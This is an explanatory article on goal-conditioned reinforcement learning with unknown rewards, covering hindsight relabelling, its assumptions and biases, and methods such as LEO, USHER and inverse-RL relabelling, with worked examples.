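# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning when the reward for each goal must be learned

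## What is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, and what does it mean for the reward to be unknown?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Ordinarily, the agent has one task, defined by one reward function. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives the agent a goal as an extra input, so that a single trained agent can carry out many tasks. A standard example is a robot arm that can push a block to whatever point on the table its operator chooses.

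A reward function has to score the agent's behaviour for each of these goals, and most work in the field assumes that it can be written as a short program. The survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) describes the problem as having a known reward function, usually a bonus for reaching the goal. The reward is known in most simulators, but not for many of the goals that people would want to give a real robot. For those goals, the learner has to infer the reward from something else, and errors in that inference become errors in what the agent learns to do.

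### The setting without goals

At each time step, the agent observes a state s, which describes the current situation, and picks an action a. The environment moves to a next state s′, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every time step before it arrives. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

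Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) distinguish two routes to such a policy: searching directly among behaviours, and estimating how useful each action is in each state. The Q-function is the usual tool for estimating usefulness. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An agent with correct Q-values needs no further planning, because it can simply take the action with the highest value. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

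Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not depend on why the agent took action a. The agent may have been exploring at random or following a policy it has since abandoned. Learning about one policy from data collected under another is called off-policy learning. It matters a great deal when there are many goals, because a step the agent took in pursuit of one goal can also teach it about another.

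### Adding the goal

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented DG learning, an algorithm for goals that change over time, such as those of a delivery robot that gets a new destination every hour. The algorithm keeps a table whose entry DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from state s to goal state g if the agent starts with action a and continues optimally. The entry is zero when s equals g. Otherwise it is one more than the expected smallest entry for g at the next state, s′. After every step the agent can update the entries for all goals, whichever goal it was seeking, because the step provides information about how s, a and s′ are related. Kaelbling wrote in a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, that the goal is relevant "only for bookkeeping purposes". With these all-goals updates, DG learning handled changing goals with about a tenth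 of the data that Q-learning needed. However, it requires a great many updates per step, and its table grows with the square of the number of states.

DG learning tests whether the state s equals the goal g, for every g in its table. This test serves as a reward, so the problem of an unknown reward can still arise even though the algorithm has no reward function. In a small grid world, the test is trivial.

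Tables of this kind are impractical for large problems. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with one learned function, typically a neural network, that takes a state and a goal as input and estimates the optimal value V(s, g), or Q(s, a, g) if it also takes an action. Nearby goals tend to have similar values, so the network can make a reasonable guess about goals it wasn't trained on, though its accuracy depends on how far they are from the training goals. In a maze of four rooms, a network trained only on goals in three of the rooms produced a policy that scored about 24 per cent on goals in the fourth, where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat the pellet at a given screen coordinate, training on 29 pellets was enough to approximate the values for five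 others.

The Q-learning rule carries over with the goal inserted:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [ r_g + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g) ]

Schaul and colleagues apply this rule to a randomly chosen step and a randomly chosen goal. They therefore need r_g, the reward for that goal at that step, even though the agent was probably pursuing a different goal when it took the step. In most of their experiments, r_g is available because each goal is a state and entering that state earns a reward of 1. They acknowledge sidestepping the "thorny issue" of where goals come from and how to represent them. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still treats their formulation, the universal value function, as standard.

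In current notation, the goal-conditioned reward r(s, a, g) is the score for taking action a in state s when the goal is g, and the policy becomes π(a | s, g). An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state to a stopping point, and the goal the agent receives at the start is the commanded goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) strictly distinguishes the commanded goal from what the episode achieved, because the mismatch between them is informative. The agent tries to maximise its expected return averaged over the goals it may receive. Changing the goal changes the reward but not how the environment responds to actions, so the same data can be used for several goals at once.

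The usual reward, in the survey by Liu and colleagues, is an indicator with a tolerance ε:

r(s, a, g) = 1 if ‖m(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The achieved-goal map m returns a goal that a given state satisfies. If the task is to push a block, the state may include joint angles, velocities and the block's position, and m picks out the position. To use the formula, someone has to supply m, a meaningful distance and a sensible ε.

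### One goal, stated in three ways

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told a Franka robot arm to "put the green container in the bowl". The arm's policy had already learned nine other tasks from human demonstrations, but at the start of training it never succeeded at this one. It often grasped the tape that was also on the table, whatever the instruction. One failed attempt ended with the tape in the bowl, and in another the arm moved the green container towards the bowl but didn't get it in.

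Suppose first that the operator states the goal as coordinates, such as a point just above the bottom of the bowl where the container's centre should be. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with goals in this format. In the tasks for a Fetch robot arm, the goal is three numbers, and the reward is 0 when the object (or the gripper, in the reaching task) is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. (Using 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 is a matter of convention.) When a simulated hand must bring a block to a full target pose, the tolerances are 1 cm and 0.1 radians. The simulator stores every position exactly, so a program can compute the reward for any target. The attempt with the tape is a success for one such goal, the point where the green container happened to end up.

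Coordinates represent the instruction poorly, though. If someone moves the bowl, the same three numbers refer to a spot on the bare table. A physical robot also has no simulator to supply the bowl's position, so a camera system has to estimate it before anyone can compute a distance.

The operator could instead supply a photograph of the container in the bowl, with states also given as camera images. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) point out that rewarding exact equality of state and goal works well enough in a small tabular world. But two photographs of a real table will almost never match pixel for pixel. They argue that rewarding visual similarity instead is unlikely to work in complex scenes, where objects vary in appearance and much of the picture has nothing to do with the goal. The photograph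 of the bowl, for example, also shows the arm and the tape. An image with both in the same places but the container still on the table could easily be closer to the photograph than an image of a real success under different lighting.

Experiments in simulation can hide this difficulty because the experimenter still has the true positions. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), which includes several tasks with camera images, evaluates its agents using a threshold on the distance to the goal state, between 1 cm and 10 cm depending on the task. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but an operator who has only a photograph of the goal doesn't know that distance.

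The instruction itself is harder still. Many states satisfy it, since the container can be upright or on its side, anywhere in the bowl, and the tape can be anywhere. There is no obvious distance between a sentence and a state, so ε has nothing to bound. A state that satisfies this instruction also satisfies others, such as "take the green container off the table". *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson et al., 2026) uses the example "fold the laundry" to show that many states can satisfy one goal and that a single state may satisfy several. An achieved-goal map that must return a single goal for each state therefore has no correct output.

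The learner also cannot easily use states as goals instead. *DAIL* (2025), which concerns agents that follow language, argues that randomness and partial views of the environment make a particular state hard to reproduce, and that a state alone lacks the meaning to be a useful label. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes existing methods for relying mostly on numerical or state-based goals fixed in advance.

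### Four conditions that pass for "unknown reward"

Whether the reward is known depends on more than the form of the goal. It helps to separate four conditions, because they call for different remedies:

- A program can compute the reward for every goal.
- The learner observes the reward for the commanded goal and for no other.
- The learner never observes the reward but has evidence about it.
- The learner cannot tell which goals an episode achieved.

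For the purpose of sharing data between goals, the reward is known only if a program can compute it for goals the agent was not told to pursue. Plappert and colleagues designed their benchmark around this requirement. The Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, the documentation for a current library of simulated robot tasks, requires the reward at each step to equal the output of a function, `compute_reward`, that takes the achieved goal and the desired goal as arguments. A learner can call that function again with any other goal. Matthews and colleagues call this "oracle access" to the reward. Hindsight relabelling, which reuses an episode for training as if the agent had collected it for another goal, ordinarily depends on this access.

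This also holds when goals are not coordinates. Matthews and colleagues adapted Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, by defining 512 goals such as standing next to a tree or collecting one piece of wood. A state can satisfy many of these goals at once, but a program can check each one from what the agent observes. Running all 512 checks identifies every goal in the set that the agent has just achieved.

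On the physical robot of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, a person judged each attempt and gave a reward of 1 or 0 for the commanded instruction. The attempt that put the tape in the bowl correctly earned a 0, but that score leaves open whether the same attempt deserved a 1 for "put the tape in the bowl". Ordinary reinforcement learning can still proceed, since it needs a reward only for the goal it is pursuing, but the update at a randomly chosen goal lacks the r_g it needs. The person could judge the other instruction as well, but each extra judgement takes work, and there are endless possible instructions. Rewards that require this kind of work are normal outside simulation. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on real robots typically relies on people labelling episodes by hand or on brittle reward functions tuned by trial and error.

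Sometimes nobody scores the learner's attempts. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that research environments usually come with a reward, while real applications often lack one or make it hard to specify. The learner may still have evidence in the form of demonstrations, preferences, or examples of success, such as photographs of green containers in bowls. A demonstration is a recording of someone, usually an expert, carrying out the task. Inferring a reward from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. A preference is a judgement that one stretch of behaviour serves the goal better than one or more others.

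The learner can use this evidence to fit a reward model, a function that estimates the goal-conditioned reward. A success classifier is a reward model that outputs the probability that a state or episode satisfies the goal.

A reward model's score is an estimate, but it is easy to mistake for a known reward because the model returns a number for any goal. The model may score a failure as a success (a false positive) or a success as a failure (a false negative). The mistake is even easier to make with vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text, because they can be asked about any video and any instruction without further training. Lee and colleagues tested 22 of them as reward models on 2,831 episodes from real robots, asking for a progress score from 1 to 5, and found none that excelled across tasks. The models have improved since those results,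 which date from January 2026, but their scores are still estimates.

The last condition would remain even if an oracle could always tell the learner correctly whether an episode satisfied a given instruction g. To learn from the attempt with the tape, the learner would still have to ask about an instruction that mentions the tape. When goals are coordinates, the achieved-goal map identifies which goal to ask about, and when there are only 512 goals, the learner can ask about all of them. Neither approach works for free language, where Xu and colleagues write that the instruction an attempt satisfied "is not observed and must be inferred". Several descriptions may also be true of one attempt, such as "pick up the tape" and "move the tape to the bowl", and the learner would learn something different from each. Or no useful description may fit, as when the arm moves around without touching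 anything.

These conditions can occur together. In Xu and colleagues' work, a human scored the robot only on the instruction it was given, and there was no record of what its failed attempts had achieved. They used a vision-language model first to propose an instruction that a failed attempt might have satisfied, and then to judge whether it had, allowing "unsure" as an answer.

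## Why does hindsight relabelling need a known reward?

In its original form, hindsight relabelling relies on two short functions that a programmer writes in advance. One supplies a goal that an episode may have met, and the other checks whether the episode met it. Xu and colleagues used a vision-language model for both tasks instead.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to deal with sparse rewards, which stay the same at every step until the agent succeeds. If the agent never succeeds, the rewards give it no basis for choosing one action over another. The paper's example is a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed, even though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

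### The procedure and its two assumptions

Hindsight experience replay repeats five steps:

1. Sample a commanded goal g and a starting state. Run the current policy with some random exploration, and record the states s_0, …, s_T and the actions.
2. For each step t, compute the reward r(s_t, a_t, g). Store the state, action, reward and next state, together with g, in the replay buffer, a memory of past steps.
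3. Choose one or more additional goals g′ for the same episode. The simplest rule is to use the goal achieved in the final state, m(s_T).
4. For each step and each g′, compute r(s_t, a_t, g′) and store a second copy of the step, with g′ in place of g and the new reward in place of the old one.
5. Draw random batches from the buffer and train on them with an off-policy algorithm.

The copies are valid because the goal doesn't affect how the environment responds to an action. But the algorithm in step 5 has to be off-policy, because the agent chose the actions while pursuing g, not g′.

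Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that every goal g has a predicate f_g, which returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for all others. They also assume an achieved-goal map m, which gives for every state s a goal that s satisfies, so that f_{m(s)}(s) = 1. The state may satisfy other goals too. The predicate determines the reward, which in their experiments is 0 if the state after the action satisfies the goal and −1 if it doesn't. They consider the assumption about m "not very restrictive", and their examples meet it easily. If every goal is a complete state, f_g checks whether the state equals g, and m returns the state unchanged. If a state is a point (x, y) and a goal specifies only x, then m returns x.

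Without m, step 3 fails because the learner has no achieved goal to attach to the copy. It could attach random goals and still compute correct rewards for them, but nearly all of those rewards would indicate failure. If there are too many goals to check each one, the learner needs a way to infer a suitable goal from the episode, or to describe the episode in words if the goals are instructions.

Step 4 fails without f_g because the map m guarantees only that the final state s_T satisfies the goal m(s_T). The rewards for the earlier steps, and for any goal that did not come from m, remain unknown.

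### Three bits by hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a task in which the state is a string of bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target string. Suppose the string has three bits and the agent starts at 000 with the commanded goal 110. It flips bit 3, then bit 1, then bit 1 again, and ends at 001. The table uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise to keep the arithmetic simple.

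| Step | State | Action | Next state | Reward for 110 (commanded) | Reward for 001 (relabelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | flip bit 3 | 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 001 | flip bit 1 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 101 | flip bit 1 | 001 | 0 | 1 |

All Q-values start at zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1. We apply the Q-learning update to the rows in order. Under the commanded goal, every update replaces 0 with 0 + 0.9 × 0, so the agent learns nothing. Under the goal 001, Q(000, flip bit 3, 001) and Q(101, flip bit 1, 001) both rise to 1.

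The agent also passed through 101, so the learner can relabel the episode again with 101 as the goal. The rewards are then 0, 1 and 0. The first pass through the rows sets Q(001, flip bit 1, 101) to 1, and the second pass sets Q(000, flip bit 3, 101) to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent now has a two-step route from 000 to 101, even though it was never told to reach 101.

The first row of the table shows why a learner needs the predicate as well as the map. The map shows only that the episode ended at 001, so a learner without the predicate might treat the last step as the only success and enter a 0 in the first row. This false negative would record the quickest way from 000 to 001 as a failure. Checking each step separately with the predicate avoids this mistake.

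With three bits, an agent would soon hit every target by luck, but each extra bit doubles the number of states, so luck quickly becomes insufficient. In the original experiment, an episode had as many steps as there were bits. DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, solved the task for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 states. With relabelling, it solved the task for up to 50 bits, or about 10^15 states. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that better exploration techniques wouldn't help plain DQN, because the agent already visits a variety of states and there are too many to search. With relabelling, the agent can succeed without visiting most states because the network takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about strings it has reached can carry over to strings it has never seen.

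### The robot experiments

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. As in the later Fetch benchmark, each goal was a target position with a fixed tolerance. DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, solved none of the tasks alone. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. Relabelling also made DDPG much better when the goal was the same in every episode.

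On the sliding task, only one rule for choosing g′ came close to perfect success. It relabelled each step with goals that the agent achieved later in the same episode. Four or eight such goals per step worked best. Beyond eight, performance fell because too few steps in the buffer still had their commanded goals.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the lifting policy on a physical Fetch robot, using a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it in simulation with about 1 cm of noise in its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. All the relabelling took place in the simulator, so the trials did not test whether anyone could have computed the rewards outside it.

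"Hindsight Experience Replay" also tested shaped rewards, which give credit for partial progress. These replaced the success reward with one based on the object's distance from the target, or on how much each action reduced that distance. DDPG then failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. The paper suggests two likely reasons. A good score on distance is not the same as ending up within the tolerance. A shaped reward also penalises moving the box the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch the box.

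That result turned out not to be general. In their 2018 benchmark, Plappert and colleagues found that agents using relabelling could also learn from distance-based rewards, although they did better with sparse ones. They suggest that sparse rewards are easier for the value network because it only has to distinguish success from failure, instead of approximating a complicated function of positions and rotations. So relabelling can work without a binary reward, but the learner must be able to recompute the reward for a new goal, replacing the distance to g with the distance to g′ just as it would replace a 0 with a 1.

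### Why the reward for the commanded goal is not enough

In the three-bit table, anyone can fill in the column for 001 because the goal's name describes the state that satisfies it. Suppose instead that the eight goals have colour names, that 110 is "red", and that the environment reports only whether the agent has achieved the commanded colour. The same episode now shows that 001 and 101 are not red, but not which colours they are. More episodes with the goal "red" would not show this either, however accurate the reported rewards. Similarly, the human who scored Xu and colleagues' robot on the commanded instruction did not indicate which other instructions its behaviour might have satisfied.

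Reweighting the data doesn't close it. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, extended relabelling to methods that adjust the policy directly and normally need fresh data for each goal. They correct for the change of goal with importance sampling, which gives more weight to data that would have been more likely under the new goal. In the notation used here, each reward in the relabelled episode contributes in proportion to

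[ ∏_k π(a_k | s_k, g′) / π(a_k | s_k, g) ] × r(s_t, g′)

where the product runs over the actions that came before that reward. The learner can compute everything in the square brackets, because these are the probabilities that its own policy assigns to its own actions. The remaining factor is the reward for the new goal, and Rauber and colleagues state outright that they suppose it is known for every combination of state and goal. Their method saves work by considering only "active" goals, those with a non-zero reward somewhere in the episode, but finding the active goals also requires the reward function.

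Software for relabelling also needs a reward that can be recomputed for a new goal. The Farama Foundation's library requires the same of the functions that decide whether an episode is over, since that can depend on the goal too. *Add environment to MakeDictObs wrapper*, a guide for users of the reinforcement learning framework Scilab-RL, lists a recomputable reward among the conditions for using hindsight experience replay. It warns that some environments, such as the simulated robot tasks in MetaWorld, don't provide one, so programmers have to add it themselves.

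Many newer methods still assume a known reward. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes better use of relabelled data by also drawing the policy towards actions suited to other goals the agent visited along the way. However, it relies on a given map from states to goals and a reward of 1 whenever the mapped state equals the goal.

### How much insight into the task does it take?

In the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS published for *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), one reviewer doubted that the assumptions were as mild as they looked and worried that the method would rarely apply "without a tremendous amount of task insight". The reviewer gave the example of a robot learning to kick a ball into a goal. To speed up learning, someone would probably have to devise subgoals that lead the robot to the ball, bring its foot into contact and then direct its aim. The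 reviewer saw little difference between this and potential-based reward shaping, in which a programmer assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds the change in potential at every step to the ordinary reward. This speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

The authors replied that there was a connection, and that relabelling had done much better than shaping in their experiments. The reviewer objected that the shaping in those experiments was not potential-based, and wanted to know which technique would do better if both had the same subgoals. The reviewer suspected that the strong results came from identifying the subgoals, not from how the algorithm used them.

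The reviewer was right about the comparison. One of the shaped rewards, the reduction in distance at each step, resembles a change in potential, but it replaced the success reward instead of being added to it. The experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of relabelling from the benefit of a well-chosen m.

The choice of m can also provide only limited help. If the gripper never touches the box, the goal achieved at the end of the episode is the box's starting position. Every step of the relabelled copy then counts as a success, and the copy teaches the agent nothing about moving boxes. A similar problem arose in the lifting task, where half of the training episodes had to begin with the box already in the gripper. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop this aid if some of the targets were on the table, which is also a choice about goals.

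Still, "tremendous" seems too strong for these tasks, where m is one line of code that looks up the object's position. The word fits much better when the goal is an instruction such as "fold the laundry", for which nobody knows how to write m or f_g by hand.

### Updating every goal at once

Choosing g′ is unnecessary if the learner can afford to update every goal after every step, as Kaelbling's DG learning did with its table. Matthews and colleagues brought this idea to large neural networks with Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A standard goal-conditioned network takes a state and one goal, and returns a value for each action. LEO's network takes only the state and returns a value for every combination of goal and action. Training moves the values for the chosen action, for all goals together, towards

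R(s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where R(s′) is a list containing one reward per goal, and the maximum is taken separately for each goal. The commanded goal appears nowhere in this update. It matters only when the agent acts, by determining which row of the output to use.

On CraftaxGC, the paper's benchmark of 512 goals in the game Craftax, LEO ran only 34 per cent slower than ordinary learning about a single goal. Making 512 relabelled copies of each step covers the same goals but was 264 times slower than LEO.

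LEO's advantage depended on the number of goals. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, it did worse than PQN, the form of Q-learning on which it is based, combined with hindsight relabelling. With all 512 goals, it clearly outperformed that combination. (Relabelling had to work differently here because a single state satisfies many goals. The best rule that Matthews and colleagues found was to make one copy with a randomly chosen achieved goal and another with a goal chosen entirely at random.)

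Even with 512 goals, LEO often did worse than the standard methods on the easy goals, probably because its network has to estimate values for all the goals at once, while a standard network can use all its capacity for the commanded goal. Dual LEO therefore trains a network of each kind on the same data. In one variant, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's. Another variant trains an ordinary policy partly to imitate LEO's preferred actions, and it had the highest average success on both versions of the game.

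The benefit is clearest for the goal of collecting one piece of coal, which the standard network never achieved when trained alone. In Dual LEO, the LEO network learned from occasions when the agent picked up coal while pursuing another goal. It soon managed to collect coal when given that goal, though not reliably. The standard network learned from these successes and became much better at the task than LEO.

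After a billion steps on the full game, the weighted-average variant's success rate was 100 per cent for collecting one piece of wood, 87 per cent for making a stone pickaxe, 57 per cent for collecting one piece of coal, 20 per cent for reaching the first dungeon level and 1 per cent for collecting one piece of iron. Learning about every goal from every step does not give the agent new experience, and the success rate rounded to zero for more than half of the 512 goals.

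LEO needs no achieved-goal map, but it depends even more on the predicates, since each step requires 512 correct rewards. For domains where computing rewards takes a lot of computation, Matthews and colleagues tested updating on only a random share of the goals each time. LEO's performance declined gradually as the share fell. Dual LEO improved little above about 60 per cent, but that share still requires roughly 300 rewards per step, or 300 billion over a run of a billion steps. A program that reads the game's observations can compute that many, but human judges could not supply them, and a large vision-language model would need a huge amount of computation. Skipping some goals also does not make the remaining rewards correct.

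### A bias that remains when every reward is correct

Relabelling can mislead a learner even when the reward is known, because in a stochastic environment the same action in the same state can have different results. Plappert and colleagues describe an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. In hindsight, this action looks like a perfect way to reach the state where the agent landed.

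The three-bit task shows how large this error can be. Suppose the agent also has a "jump" action that leads to one of the eight strings at random, so its true chance of reaching 001 is 1 in 8. Commanded goals are also random, the agent jumps immediately, and the buffer stores each episode once with its commanded goal and once with the goal it achieved. Out of 64 episodes, about 8 will have 001 as their commanded goal, and about 1 of those will succeed. About 8 of the 64 jumps will land on 001, and relabelling turns these into 8 more examples with the goal 001, all of them successes. The buffer then contains about 16 examples for this goal, 9 of them successes, so jumping appears to work 56 per cent of the time instead of the true 12.5 per cent.

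Every reward in those 16 examples is correct. The distortion comes from selecting the goal after seeing the outcome. So if a learner with a reward model overrates risky actions, the reward model may not be the cause.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that this happens in general. If any environment with finitely many states is given an extra action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there, hindsight relabelling will overestimate the value of that action for every goal. They also proved that the bias disappears in deterministic environments if the agent can reach every target from every starting state. This helps explain why relabelling works so well in robot simulators, and why Plappert and colleagues had not noticed the problem in practice.

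Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, describe the problem as survivorship bias and constructed tasks in which it does real damage. In one, an agent trained with relabelling learned to drive through red lights. They derived how much the choice of goal distorts the apparent odds of each next state. Leaving out some of the conditions, the relationship is

P(s′ | s, a, g′) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g′ | s′) / P(g′ | s, a)

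where P(g′ | ·) is the probability that relabelling will select g′ from the rest of the episode. For a jump that lands on 001, the fraction is 1 divided by 1/8, so among the relabelled copies a 1 in 8 chance looks like a certainty. USHER learns to estimate these probabilities and weights each update to cancel the distortion.

On a simulated throwing task with a 50 per cent chance of wind, the correction raised success from 55 to 75 per cent. For a simulated wheeled robot whose short route was sometimes blocked, it raised success from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent. The physical robot reached 6 goals out of 10 with the correction and 4 without it, but that is too few trials to show much. Schramm and colleagues report that the method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. It also demands more of the reward function, because it trains partly on goals drawn at random from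 the whole goal space and needs a correct reward for each.

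## Can relabelling be extended to goals that are not states?

Hindsight relabelling is simplest when an episode's final state identifies a goal that the episode achieved. Many tasks cannot be identified by a final state, such as making a legged robot run at 2 metres per second or move quickly without using much energy. Every episode does these things to some degree, so an achieved-goal map cannot single out one achieved task. But each task still has a reward function, and the learner can work out which of these functions makes the episode look like a good attempt.

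*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) derives the best way to choose which task to attach to an episode and shows that this is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The learner already has a reward function for every candidate task, so it infers only the task, whereas most inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function itself.

### Deriving the best label

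Eysenbach and colleagues write ψ for a task, which can be a goal state, a target speed or a list of weights on different aspects of behaviour. The task's reward is r_ψ(s, a), and p(ψ) is the probability that the agent receives that task. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and R_ψ(τ) is the sum of its rewards under task ψ.

The derivation uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which aims to produce a variety of good trajectories instead of only the best one. One extra unit of reward should make a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely. The ideal joint distribution of trajectories and tasks is therefore

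p(τ, ψ) = p(ψ) × p(s_1) ∏_t p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) × exp(R_ψ(τ)) / Z(ψ)

The partition function Z(ψ) is the total of p(s_1) ∏_t p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) exp(R_ψ(τ)) over all trajectories. Dividing by it makes the trajectory probabilities for each task add up to one. Z(ψ) is large for a task that gives high rewards to many trajectories.

The learner has its own joint distribution, q(τ, ψ), and tries to bring it close to the ideal one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is to maximise

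−KL(q ‖ p) = E_q [ log p(τ, ψ) − log q(τ, ψ) ]

If the learner writes q(τ, ψ) as p(ψ) q(τ | ψ), it holds the tasks fixed and improves the trajectories. That is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It can instead write q(τ, ψ) as q(τ) q(ψ | τ), hold the stored trajectories fixed and improve the task labels. Substituting this into the objective gives

E_q [ log p(ψ) + R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ) − log q(ψ | τ) ] + terms that do not depend on ψ

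The probabilities of the starting state and of the environment's responses are among the terms that drop out, because they are the same whatever the task. For any one trajectory, what remains is, up to a constant, the negative KL divergence between q(ψ | τ) and a distribution proportional to p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ)). It is highest when the two match:

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp( Σ_t r_ψ(s_t, a_t) − log Z(ψ) )

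Bayes' rule gives the same formula for the probability that someone who produced τ was pursuing ψ, which is how maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning interprets human demonstrations.

Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that these labels never move the data further from the ideal distribution, since keeping the commanded tasks is always an option. But the proof doesn't cover the policy that an algorithm learns from the data. When they relabelled every sample, learning was often worse than with no relabelling, so they relabelled only half the samples in their off-policy experiments. They suspect that the commanded tasks provide useful examples of failure.

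### Recovering ordinary goal relabelling

Suppose each task is a goal state, and the reward is −∞ if the last state of the episode differs from the goal and 0 otherwise. Since exp(−∞) is 0, every goal except the final state s_T gets probability zero. The formula then reduces to relabelling with the final state, which is the simplest rule in hindsight experience replay. Z(ψ) has no effect because only one goal is left.

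The relabelling formula affects the choice of label when a state satisfies several goals. If the green container ends up in the bowl, the episode satisfies both "put the green container in the bowl" and "take the green container off the table". The episode earns a total reward of 0 under both instructions, so with equal priors their probabilities are proportional to 1/Z(ψ), where Z(ψ) measures how many trajectories satisfy the instruction, weighted by their probability. If Z(ψ) is ten times as large for the second instruction, the first is ten times as likely to become the label. The formula thus favours the more specific description, but it still needs a correct check of whether each description is satisfied.

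Eysenbach and colleagues concede that a reward of −∞ is rarely the measure of success people care about. The formula also has the same bias towards lucky actions that Blier and Ollivier proved for ordinary relabelling, so a label that is optimal for this objective can still mislead the learner.

### Two trajectories and two tasks

The partition function matters most when some tasks give higher rewards than others. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* illustrates this with a diagram of two trajectories and two tasks, and an invented example can show the same thing. Suppose a robot can either stand still or run while stumbling a little, and these two trajectories are equally likely before rewards are considered. The "stay upright" task gives high rewards for both, while the "run" task gives lower rewards.

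| Trajectory | Reward, upright | Reward, run | Reward − log Z, upright | Reward − log Z, run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 10 | 1 | −0.13 | −3.05 |
| Runs and stumbles | 8 | 4 | −2.13 | −0.05 |

If the learner labels each trajectory with the task that gives it the highest reward, both trajectories become examples of staying upright. The running trajectory gets this label because its reward is 8 for staying upright and 4 for running, even though it is better at running than the other trajectory and worse at staying upright. The learner would then have no examples for the "run" task.

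The partition functions are

log Z(upright) = log(e^10 + e^8) ≈ 10.13

log Z(run) = log(e^1 + e^4) ≈ 4.05

Subtracting them produces the last two columns. Standing still now scores highest under "stay upright", and running scores highest under "run". If both tasks are equally common, the formula gives these labels probabilities of 95 and 89 per cent.

Adding 5 to both rewards for staying upright would change nothing, because log Z(upright) would also rise by 5. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to the reward for one target speed in half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. The constant made no difference when the learner used the partition function, but without it the learner relabelled far too many trajectories with that speed and the resulting policy was poor. The experiment tested only an offset, although they describe the result as robustness to reward scaling.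 Multiplying a task's rewards does not cancel in the same way, because it changes the differences in reward between trajectories.

In realistic environments, nobody can add up the rewards of all possible trajectories. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the partition function as intractable in general, so algorithms have to approximate it. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it from the batch of 32 steps that the learner is about to train on. They score each step under each of the batch's tasks by its soft Q-value, which is the expected future reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. They then average the exponentiated scores for each task. The estimate therefore reflects how high a task's scores are across recent experience, rather than across all possible trajectories.

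### What relabelling achieved in experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, Hindsight Inference for Policy Improvement (HIPI), has two versions. One trains an off-policy algorithm on the relabelled steps. The other uses behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in the data, and gives the policy the inferred task as an extra input.

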